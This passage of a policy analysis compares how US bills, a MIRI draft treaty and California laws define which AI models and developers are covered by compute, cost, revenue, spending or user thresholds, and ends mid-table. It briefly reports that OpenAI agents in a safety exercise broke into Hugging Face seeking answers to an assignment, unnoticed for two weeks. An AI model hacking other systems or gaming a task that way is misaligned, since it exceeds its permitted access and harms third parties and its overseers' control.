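The AI Kill Switch Act would use one official price, which solves part of the problem that Bommasani and colleagues saw in comparing costs. A developer that owns its chips may pay much less per hour than one that rents them, but the bill would treat them alike. It is less clear about which computing counts. "Developed" could include failed runs and early experiments as well as the final training run, so a cost test raises the same accounting questions as a compute threshold.

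Like SB 1047's cost condition, the threshold also moves as chip prices change. An H100 at 40% utilization performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the compute needed to reach the cost threshold is:

operations = ($100 million ÷ price per chip-hour) × 1.44 × 10^18

| Price per H100-hour | Chip-hours for $100 million | Operations at the threshold | Does a 10^26 model meet the cost test? |
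|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 25 million | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| $2.00 | 50 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| $1.00 | 100 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | No |
| $0.50 | 200 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | No |
| $0.25 | 400 million | 5.8 × 10^26 | No |

A newer chip that does twice the work for the same $2 has the same effect as an H100 at $1. If the price of computing halved every two years, the threshold would rise eightfold in six years, from 7.2 × 10^25 to 5.8 × 10^26 operations. Any improvement in training methods over that time would let even more capable models stay below it.

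SB 1047 based a model's cost on prices at the start of training, so later price changes could not affect whether it met the cost test. The AI Kill Switch Act refers to the "prevailing" price without giving a date. Under a literal reading, a model trained with 10^26 operations would meet the cost test while a chip-hour cost $2 and stop meeting it once the price fell below about $1.45. Its developer could then drop the shutdown system even though the model would be just as dangerous.

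The bill provides a remedy by requiring the secretary to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The cost condition gets harder to meet as chips get cheaper, but if chip prices halved, lowering the cost figure to $50 million would keep the compute threshold where it was. More firms will pass $500 million each year as AI revenue grows, so the secretary might also have to raise the revenue figure if the aim were to reach only the largest companies.

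### What counts as revenue from a model

SB 53 uses a company's total revenue, so a grocery chain that trained one large model could fall in the top tier. The AI Kill Switch Act counts only revenue from the AI system, which fits the bill's purpose better but is much harder to calculate. For example, an office software company with 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month would take in $2.4 billion a year. The bill would not cover the company if its accountants attributed 15% of that revenue ($360 million) to its AI assistant, but it would if they attributed 25% ($600 million).

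The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, as the revenue floor in the Great American AI Act draft did. Because it applies to each system separately, even an established company's new release would start with no revenue to count. The bill doesn't state that successive versions count as one technology, but the secretary could, and probably should, treat them that way. Otherwise, the newest and most capable model would often be exempt from the shutdown duty.

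Like that draft, the AI Kill Switch Act does not cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. It goes further by exempting companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use. A laboratory funded by a billionaire could give millions of people free access for personal use, and the bill would not require it to have a way to turn the model off.

On the other hand, the bill covers companies that operate systems built on someone else's model. TechTarget expects the revenue test to limit the bill mainly to major AI developers and system builders. A system builder can cut off its own customers, but it usually cannot stop the underlying model from running elsewhere. If the model's developer is too small to be covered, the shutdown duty falls on the company less able to carry it out.

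The incident that prompted the bill would not have triggered its emergency powers either. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* points out that the bill's definition of an incident excludes events during structured testing, which is when OpenAI's models escaped. No coverage threshold would fix this fault in the definition.

### Regulating the company as a whole

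Ball and Ramakrishnan propose defining coverage by company. A developer that spends enough on advanced AI research would have duties covering all its activities that create serious risk, whichever model is involved. Their example threshold is $1 billion spent in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms work at the frontier.

Much of their argument concerns dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign government build powerful models, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a highly capable AI agent has no secret information about biological weapons, but a much weaker model from the same developer does. If a rule required testing only the stronger model, that model might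 be judged safe and the weaker one might never be tested.

Some supporters of defining coverage by company compare AI companies with banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because what its maker does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run, so the law supervises the institution. An AI service is like a bank's product, since its developer keeps changing the model, its safeguards and the tools connected to it.

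Supervising the company also removes the need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The FRONTIER Act requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" model, and developers will argue about what is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require reports at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies, with extra reports before especially risky decisions. How a developer divided its products into models would then not affect what it had to disclose.

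This is a good argument for broad duties, but it doesn't require dropping compute as the trigger. A law can apply to any company that has trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations, and regulate the whole company. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already do some of this, and the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers also use spending on AI as a criterion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this kind of hybrid as a sensible intermediate step, though they expect the compute threshold to need revising more often than a spending threshold.

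### The wrong companies

Spending is a better test than revenue for a laboratory funded by investors. A company with $1.5 billion in yearly research costs and no customers would meet the Carnegie paper's threshold from the start. It would also know early that it was covered, because the test includes planned spending and companies set budgets before they begin training.

A smaller developer could still build a dangerous model. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $140 million, as estimated earlier, a company could complete two in a year, spend another $300 million on staff and experiments, and remain more than $400 million below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek in arguing against size thresholds in general. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely to companies behind the frontier, and that they have no very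 good answer for that case. They argue, correctly, that the leading firms would still need special supervision, but this leaves the other firms unregulated.

The opposite mistake is to include a large company whose AI work is harmless. A carmaker might spend $3 billion a year on software that steers cars, and a drug company might spend as much on predicting how molecules behave. The Carnegie paper's sample text tries to exclude such companies by counting only research on models that are trained on broad data and meant to handle many kinds of intellectual task at roughly human level or above. That would probably exclude the carmaker. But the company test would still depend on a description of the company's models, and lawyers could argue at length about whether a research program had the "foreseeable aim" of matching human reasoning.

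Companies might also divide the work among subsidiaries so that each spends less than $1 billion. Banking and labor law already have ways to treat related businesses as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such an attempt would be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier.

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by Ball (2025), adds up spending across affiliates and treats 25% of the voting interests as enough for control. A developer could still place work with a company in which it held 20%, although payments for contracted research would count toward the developer's total.

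### Counting users

Ball's draft has no compute threshold and uses different tests for different duties. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research over 36 months must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that has at least 25 million monthly users in the United States, and whose products minors might foreseeably use, must publish a specification of how its models are supposed to behave. Developers of language models designed mainly for children must publish a specification regardless of how many users they have.

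The split follows the advice of Bommasani and colleagues to measure what the law is meant to control. The number of people using a chatbot is directly relevant to concerns about how it talks to teenagers. But it is a poor measure of catastrophic risk, since a model that helps 500 laboratories design viruses has few users, and a model that a company keeps for itself has no outside users.

A test based on user counts also takes effect late. The draft averages users over the previous 12 months, so a new chatbot with 60 million users from its first month would reach an average of 25 million after five months. Its developer would then have 120 days to publish the specification, which puts the deadline about nine months after launch. The spending test can be slower still, because a newly covered developer's deadline runs from the date its audited accounts first show spending above $1 billion. A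 start-up that crossed the threshold in February 2027 and received its audited accounts in April 2028 would have until August 2028 to publish a framework.

A threshold based on user numbers also needs a definition of "user". The draft counts people who start a logged-in session or make a request through the developer's programming interface. This would leave out people who use a chatbot without an account, so a company near the threshold would have a reason to stop asking for logins. The Federal Trade Commission could write more detailed counting rules.

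### Matching the test to the duty

The tests differ most in when a developer learns the answer, and that limits which duties each can support.

| Test | How clear it is | When the developer knows | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Poor until experts agree on tests | Late in training or afterward | Test less thoroughly |
| Cost of computing | Good once an official sets the price and says what counts | Before training | Train more cheaply |
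| Revenue from the model | Poor for bundled products | After the year ends | Offer it free or keep it internal |
| Spending on AI research | Fair, if the law defines the research | At budget time, if plans count | Reclassify spending |
| Number of users | Fair, with counting rules | Months after release | Drop logins |

Security requirements for training need a test that the developer can apply before training starts, so they have to rely on the cost of computing or planned research spending. A power to block a release should depend on evidence about the model itself, because a developer shouldn't lose a product merely for having a large budget. Revenue is useful mainly for deciding how much paperwork a company can afford.

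Combining tests can help, but the effect depends on whether a model must meet all of them or just one. The AI Kill Switch Act joins its cost and revenue tests with "and", so it covers only models that meet both. Joining them with "or" would bring in an expensive commercial model in its first year on the market, along with cheaply trained models that earn a lot of money, though the billionaire's laboratory would still be exempt. The EU's AI Act also lets a model qualify in more than one way. As Bommasani and colleagues describe it, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but officials can also consider test results, the size of the training data or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert them to a model that falls outside the numerical criteria.

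An "or" rule will cover more harmless developers, which is tolerable if the first duty is to file a report or run a standard evaluation, but would be hard to defend for a license or a shutdown order. It also gives officials more discretion, and a developer below every numerical threshold could still turn out to be covered after it had finished training.

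## Two rejections of narrow targeting: halt large-scale development, or regulate only uses

Tests of capability, cost and company size are all meant to single out a few models or developers. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would instead stop most advanced AI development until the government has rules for it. Many people in the AI industry object to thresholds because they want the law to leave development unregulated and punish those who use AI to do harm.

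### Why stop everything

A threshold covers the models that are hardest to build when Congress writes it. Companies a year or two behind will probably soon match those models, and some may need less compute to do it. A law that covers only the largest training runs would miss many of these later models, which a general halt would stop.

A halt should also be easier to enforce. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier has to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An inspector enforcing a ban on building data centers mostly needs to check whether anyone is building one. Understaffing also matters less under a halt, because nobody may proceed until the office has caught up, while an overstretched office that reviews models one at a time may let a dangerous one through.

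The sponsors doubt that companies will stop voluntarily. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 3, 2026 announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards. It accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises. Casar said that relying on each company's tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

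An obvious problem with a domestic halt is that developers in other countries might continue. Sanders's bill cites statements by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that they would support slowing down if others did too, but the bill would bind only the United States. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A domestic halt would still stop several of the world's leading developers, and it would gain time if their foreign rivals are well behind. It would gain much less if those rivals could catch up within a few months and did not intend to stop.

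### S. 4214: no new data centers

Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, S. 4214, on March 25, 2026. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, calls it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill would prohibit anyone from starting, continuing or upgrading an "artificial intelligence data center". It contains no compute threshold and doesn't regulate models directly.

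The definition covers the buildings and equipment on one site, or on connected sites, under common ownership or control. The site must also meet one of these conditions:

- Someone uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale".
- It has a power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and it can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool individual components with liquid.

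The first condition has no minimum size, and the bill doesn't define "at scale". The second doesn't mention AI. At 1,400 watts per H100, including cooling and the rest of the server, 20 megawatts would run about 14,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little under seven months. The 20-megawatt figure is therefore low enough to include sites that could train a frontier model, and 14,000 H100s is far below the 100,000 at which S. 5616 would have required owners to report.

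Plenty of other computing fits the same description. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory simulates nuclear weapons on El Capitan, a liquid-cooled supercomputer that draws about 30 megawatts. The bill has no exemption for government machines, so the laboratory could not upgrade El Capitan. Some large bitcoin mines submerge their hardware in liquid and would be covered, even though mining chips can't train a language model. Read literally, the definition also includes a bank's 25-megawatt data center full of ordinary servers if even one rack can take 20 kilowatts, about what two eight-H100 servers draw.

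The second condition is simple to enforce because an inspector can check power and cooling from the building plans without knowing what the machines compute. The first is better aimed at AI, but applying it requires finding out what the machines are running. If the sponsors had joined the two with "and", the bitcoin mine would be exempt, but officials would have to investigate use at every large site. With "or", officials can act on the plans alone, but they also stop a good deal of work unrelated to AI.

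Whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose. Sanders also objects to data centers because of their effects on electricity bills, the climate and nearby communities, and a bitcoin mine draws as much power as an AI data center of the same capacity. But stopping a weather supercomputer does nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe.

The moratorium also leaves existing data centers running. A developer that already has 100,000 H100s could complete a dozen runs of 10^26 operations in a year, and its researchers could keep looking for better training methods. S. 4214 would limit how fast computing power grows, which may well slow development, but it would not stop anyone from training a more dangerous model on the machines they already have.

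### What would end the moratorium

Under S. 4214, construction could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws that ensure all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release.
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, with policies to prevent job losses.
- New data centers don't raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
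- Affected communities can approve or reject each project.
- The projects receive no government subsidies and create union jobs.

One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Only the first condition has much to do with dangerous models. Even if Congress set up a very strict safety review, the moratorium would continue, because a new data center might still raise electricity bills. It's also hard to see how any law could "ensure" that AI will not displace workers.

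A later Congress could repeal the moratorium whether or not the listed conditions had been met, and no official or court would have to certify that they had. The list is therefore best read as the sponsors' terms for a deal.

In the meantime, the secretary of energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, covering its finances, water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. The bill doesn't require the reports to include the number of chips or what they are used for, so they would be a poor substitute for a hardware registry. The secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect data centers and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fine or prison term for building anyway.

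### Exports under S. 4214

The bill would also require the Commerce Department to block exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the American moratorium. It defines "computing infrastructure hardware" as semiconductors and anything that contains integrated circuits, including networking equipment and storage. The ban would depend on the intended use, so if France lacked comparable laws, a company could still export a laptop for an office in Paris but not hard drives for an AI data center outside the city.

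No country clearly meets that standard, which requires approval of AI products before release, protection against job losses and local votes on data centers, among other things. Britain and Japan would therefore face the same ban as China from the day of enactment, unless the secretary of commerce interpreted "comparable" very generously. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, would let allies buy chips, with checks that the chips stay where they are supposed to be.

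Without the export ban, companies that can't build in Texas would put their chips in Norway or Malaysia. The ban would also give other governments a reason to pass similar laws, but an equally good reason to buy from Huawei. And the United States would be denying allies hardware for failing to pass laws that it had not passed either.

The bill also has a drafting problem. It defines "artificial intelligence data center" only for the section on construction, but the section on exports uses the term too. A court would probably apply the same definition to both, and the export ban would then cover networking equipment for a foreign bitcoin mine.

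### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's next bill targets AI models rather than buildings. They published a two-page summary on September 3 and introduced the full text, S. 5493 in the Senate, on September 23. The bill would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence", temporarily pause work on "advanced AI" and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Only the pause relies on compute. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the sponsors define advanced AI as a system trained with at least 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the usual US threshold and matches the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Such a run costs about $14 million on H100s at $2 an hour each, and a cluster of 100,000 finishes it in under three days. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B comfortably exceeded this level in 2024, so the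 pause would apply to models well behind the frontier.

The pause would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

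That arrangement gives a president a lot of control over how long the pause lasts, because the president nominates the department's leaders, subject to Senate confirmation. A president who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts empty, while one who opposed it, as Trump presumably would, could fill them quickly and approve minimal rules.

The sponsors' summary includes no limits on chips or data centers in the United States. It mentions hardware only indirectly, by listing export controls among the ways to stop other countries from building superintelligence. The department would still have to find out who was running training jobs of 10^25 operations. This would be harder than enforcing a threshold of 10^26, because many more companies can afford the smaller run.

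### Does the ban reach human-level AI?

The permanent ban has no compute threshold, so its scope depends on the definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described it as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Researchers usually call a system that only matches human performance artificial general intelligence. The summary's wording would have banned such a system, even though the bill's name suggests a ban on something more capable.

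Press accounts of the introduced text describe a higher bar. According to Stan, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) also uses the word "exceeds". The change addresses part of the criticism, because a system that only matches human performance would no longer qualify on that ground.

The definition doesn't specify which humans to compare AI with. Current models already outperform the average adult on many written tasks, but outperforming the leading specialist in most fields is a much stricter standard. A court would also have to decide which tasks count. If a system writes better contracts than most lawyers but can't do manual tasks, it matters whether "most domains" includes physical work.

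A system also counts as superintelligent if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This criterion doesn't compare the system with people, and it is closer to what the sponsors fear. It is hard to test, though, because nobody can safely run the full experiment.

The bill's treatment of lesser systems has drawn stronger criticism. It would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports six such traits, any one of which is enough. They include being able to:

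- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would outlaw models already in use. The criminal penalties can reach 20 years in prison and apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

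Reason is right about this, and the problem goes beyond the leading laboratories. The ban has no minimum level of compute, and small language models can deceive people too, so a student who downloads one might "possess" a banned system. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. That is a fair description of the pause, but the ban would still apply to a model with one of the listed traits.

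The sponsors partly address this in their September 3 summary, which says the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A developer might therefore be able to keep a model after training it not to hack or deceive. That could work for some traits, but removing a model's ability to speed up AI research would be much harder, because that ability consists largely of writing good code and running experiments.

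The precursor ban also makes the temporary pause hard to understand. If today's frontier models already have banned traits, they are permanently prohibited, and the department would have little left to approve when the pause ended. The ban would fit the rest of the bill better if its definition covered these traits only at a dangerous level.

In November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. He thought it might attract Republicans. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, which according to Reason uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

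Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support S. 5493 in a personal capacity. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares many of the sponsors' concerns, praised the sponsors for pushing Congress to act but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". Fortune described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that sets compute limits for a general halt. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the usual US threshold, and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23. It would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations under monitoring.

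The draft also covers far smaller quantities of hardware than any US bill that sets a minimum. Owners of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them in declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $400,000. At 40% utilization, they would need roughly five years to perform 10^24 operations and 18 days to perform 10^22.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Where the line falls | Rough equivalent |
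|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 | Building or upgrading data centers | AI "at scale", or 20 megawatts with dense racks or liquid cooling | 14,000 H100s for the power test |
| S. 5493, pause | Work on advanced AI | 10^25 operations | $14 million run |
| S. 5493, permanent ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | No compute threshold | None |
| MIRI draft | Large training runs | 10^24 operations | $1.4 million run |

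The treaty sets low limits because it is meant to prevent a catastrophe that even one unreported project could cause. A government can tolerate some evasion of a reporting law because it loses only information. Under the treaty, inspectors have to worry about small clusters that someone might link together and about researchers who find ways to do more with less compute. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research, which a construction ban or compute limit cannot do.

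The draft would also affect many more people, since a university department or a modest-sized company might buy sixteen chips. It depends on the United States and China leading a coalition that lets inspectors verify how chips are used. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't yet exist. But the draft does directly address the objection that rivals would continue development, which S. 4214 leaves to an export ban and S. 5493 to later diplomacy.

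### Governor Newsom's veto

The other rejection of narrow targeting focuses on how people use AI. Its best-known official statement is Governor Newsom's September 29, 2024 veto message on SB 1047. The bill covered models based on compute and cost. Newsom objected that it ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them.

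A company might use a very large model to suggest recipes while a hospital uses a tiny one to decide which patients need urgent care. SB 1047 would have regulated the developer of the first model but not the developer of the second. It is reasonable to object to this on medical safety grounds, but the bill was about mass casualties and other catastrophic harm, and the recipe model might also be able to help with a cyberattack.

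Newsom also warned that "smaller, specialized models" could prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a focus on size might give the public a false sense of security. If he is right, a legislature should look at what models of any size can do, but it doesn't follow that it should wait to see how people use them.

Newsom didn't object to acting early. He wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. Like SB 1047, SB 53, which he signed a year later, applies regardless of where a model is used. Fortune reports that in September 2026 he signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. His veto message is still a useful statement of the argument for regulating uses, though he hasn't followed that argument as governor.

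### The argument for regulating uses

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who campaigned against SB 1047, compares an AI model to an electric motor. The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker can't know which. Regulators set safety rules for the dialysis machine, but nobody limits the size of motors in general. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has large investments in AI companies, likewise urges Congress to punish harmful uses rather than regulate development. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued that policy should address what AI systems do, not how developers build them.

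Much of the law needed to regulate uses of AI already exists. A lender that refuses credit because of an applicant's race breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act whether it used a frontier model, a spreadsheet or no software at all. The agencies that enforce such laws already know the industries concerned, which a new AI office would take years to learn. Congress can fill gaps in the law without setting a compute threshold, as it did with the Take It Down Act.

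Rules on how AI is used can also apply before anyone is hurt. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required companies to take precautions when using AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A small developer with no customers in those fields would have had no obligations under it.

Reason applies a version of this argument to S. 5493, objecting that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is strong against a prison sentence for possessing a model but weaker against a duty to test or report, because governments often require precautions for things that have not yet hurt anyone, such as inspections of new elevators before they carry passengers.

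The motor comparison also has limits, because a user can switch a general-purpose model from recipes to malicious code by typing a different request, while a factory would have to rebuild a blender to turn it into a weapon. Often only the developer can make the model refuse. If the law punished only users, the most effective precaution would be voluntary for the developer.

### Harm before or without deployment

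A law that regulates only uses works best when there is a user to hold responsible. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, there was no user in the ordinary sense, because no customer had asked for the attack. More than a thousand AI agents took part while looking for answers to an assignment in a safety exercise, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Federal law against hacking mostly punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally, and it would be difficult to show that a company running a safety test meant its models to break into another company.

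A model can also have large effects before it has any customers. Reason reports an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. If that process produced a dangerous system, the danger would arise inside the laboratory, where thieves could also copy the system's parameters. A rule about hiring or lending would not govern how well the company guarded them.

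Supporters of use regulation can answer that a company's own research and testing are also uses. Congress could write rules for both. But rules requiring secure testing environments, limits on internal agents and protection for unreleased models would regulate development, and legislators would again have to decide which developers to cover.

Penalties after the fact also deter less when the harm could be enormous. If a company with $2 billion in assets caused $500 billion in damage, it would go bankrupt after paying at most 0.4% of the cost. Its owners would therefore have no financial reason to spend more on preventing a $500 billion disaster than on preventing a $2 billion one. Insurance requirements could help with moderate losses but couldn't compensate the victims of an epidemic that killed millions.

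Regulating uses works better than a compute threshold for discrimination, fraud and unsafe medical advice, because a threshold would miss most of the systems involved. Regulating uses does much less about theft, loss of control and weapons. The FRONTIER Act makes roughly this division, with federal duties for catastrophic risk and state rules for use.

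## Does training compute still identify the most capable models?

The FRONTIER Act and the state laws it resembles impose their catastrophic-risk duties only on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so they work only if the models that pose that risk exceed that threshold. The strongest evidence so far that some do not came on December 4, 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan was the lead author of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 paper that gave compute thresholds much of their scientific basis.

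### What the disclosure covers

Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first large run. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, confirmed this on social media. California's SB 53 also counts these later stages, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so the models are probably below the law's threshold too.

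Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did. He suspects that the models below that threshold are mainly versions of Opus 4, which he had earlier guessed took about 3 × 10^26 operations. If he is right about which models Kaplan meant, his estimate was at least three times too high. Kaplan says that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high. Officials who relied on outside estimates to find unreported frontier models could also have overestimated the compute used.

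Kaplan attributes the low totals to better training methods, which he says have contributed more than compute to the recent growth in capabilities. According to 机器之心's Chinese-language article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also suggested that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single run.

### A frontier developer's other models

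Suppose a company trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and a better one with 8 × 10^25 in 2026. The first model makes the company a frontier developer under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, and the company remains one after training the second. But the second model is not a frontier model under either law.

According to the National Law Review, SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified frontier model, so the company would not need one for its better model. The FRONTIER Act might not require the company's safety framework to cover that model either, because the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. The secretary of commerce could not issue an emergency order against the model unless it derived from one already under an order.

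Legislators could close this gap fairly easily by applying a frontier developer's duties to every model the developer releases that performs about as well as its frontier models on standard tests. The developer already has staff to run the tests, and it could not escape the duties by training more efficiently.

The law is harder to apply to a company whose training runs have all stayed below 10^26 operations, because the company isn't a frontier developer and has no existing duties that could be extended. If Kaplan is right about what 10^26 operations can achieve, such a company could train one of the best models in the world without being covered. His disclosure doesn't show that a leading company has escaped the law, since Anthropic is probably covered because of its largest models.

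### How quickly the requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency improves as better algorithms, data and training techniques reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Measuring their combined effect requires comparing models from different years, which is difficult because the tests keep changing. An old test may be too easy to distinguish a new model from its rivals.

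Ho and colleagues dealt with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by putting models and tests on one scale. Their method resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability score and each test a difficulty score, and chooses the scores that best explain the results:

expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

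Here s measures how sharply a test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%. If s is 1 and the model's capability is two points above the test's difficulty, it should score about 88%. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results connect those tests.

Using a single scale for every model, Ho and colleagues compared capability with training compute and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in one year would take about 1.7 × 10^25 the next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after.

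Other estimates are much lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain from improvements to the core learning algorithm at less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The table compares the two rates, using the earlier figure of $140 million for 10^26 operations and assuming constant chip prices.

| Time since a capability first took 10^26 operations | Needed at sixfold a year | Needed at 30% a year |
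|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 ($23 million) | 7.7 × 10^25 ($108 million) |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 ($3.9 million) | 5.9 × 10^25 ($83 million) |
| Three years | 4.6 × 10^23 ($650,000) | 4.6 × 10^25 ($64 million) |

Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. The lower one leaves out gains from better data and from training small models on the outputs of large ones, while the sixfold figure includes anything that raises a test score. The broader measure is more relevant to a compute threshold, because a model that can design a weapon is equally dangerous whether a new algorithm or better data reduced the compute needed to train it. The sixfold figure may be too high, though, because developers prepare their models for well-known tests, and a better score doesn't always mean a more capable model.

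The bottom rows of the sixfold column are the least reliable, because many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Compared with the design it replaced, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 6 in runs of 10^15 operations, 28 in runs of 10^17, and an estimated 91 at the scale at which researchers introduced it in 2017. A developer with a small budget may therefore gain much less than the column implies. This offers little reassurance near the threshold, because runs of 10^25 operations are large enough to benefit from most of these methods.

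Even as the compute needed for a given capability falls, the most capable models would stay above the threshold of 10^26 operations if every leading company responded to better methods by training even larger models. Last year's capabilities would become available below the threshold, and the sixfold estimate is about those older capabilities. Kaplan's disclosure is more troubling for supporters of thresholds because it concerns models that were at the frontier when Anthropic released them.

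### The loss records

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published another kind of evidence, the company's record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss is a model's loss before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured it on its own code for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and for one unreleased model.

METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. 机器之心 gives the range as four to ten times. OpenAI is very unlikely to have achieved this just by using more compute. If loss follows a power law, making it fall seven times as fast means raising the yearly growth factor in compute to the seventh power. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow by a factor of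 4^7, or about 16,000, every year. Even a fourfold acceleration would require compute to grow by a factor of 4^4, or 256, every year.

So better methods or better data must account for most of the change. Some of it may be less impressive than it looks, since adding code to the training data would lower a model's loss on code without helping much elsewhere. METR also found that general capability scores had not sped up nearly as much.

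Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own losses, along with capability scores for both companies' models. Anthropic calculates these scores with its own version of the Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* method, which combines many tests into one scale and builds on the work of Ho and colleagues. 机器之心 reproduces the figures for four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
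|---|---|---|
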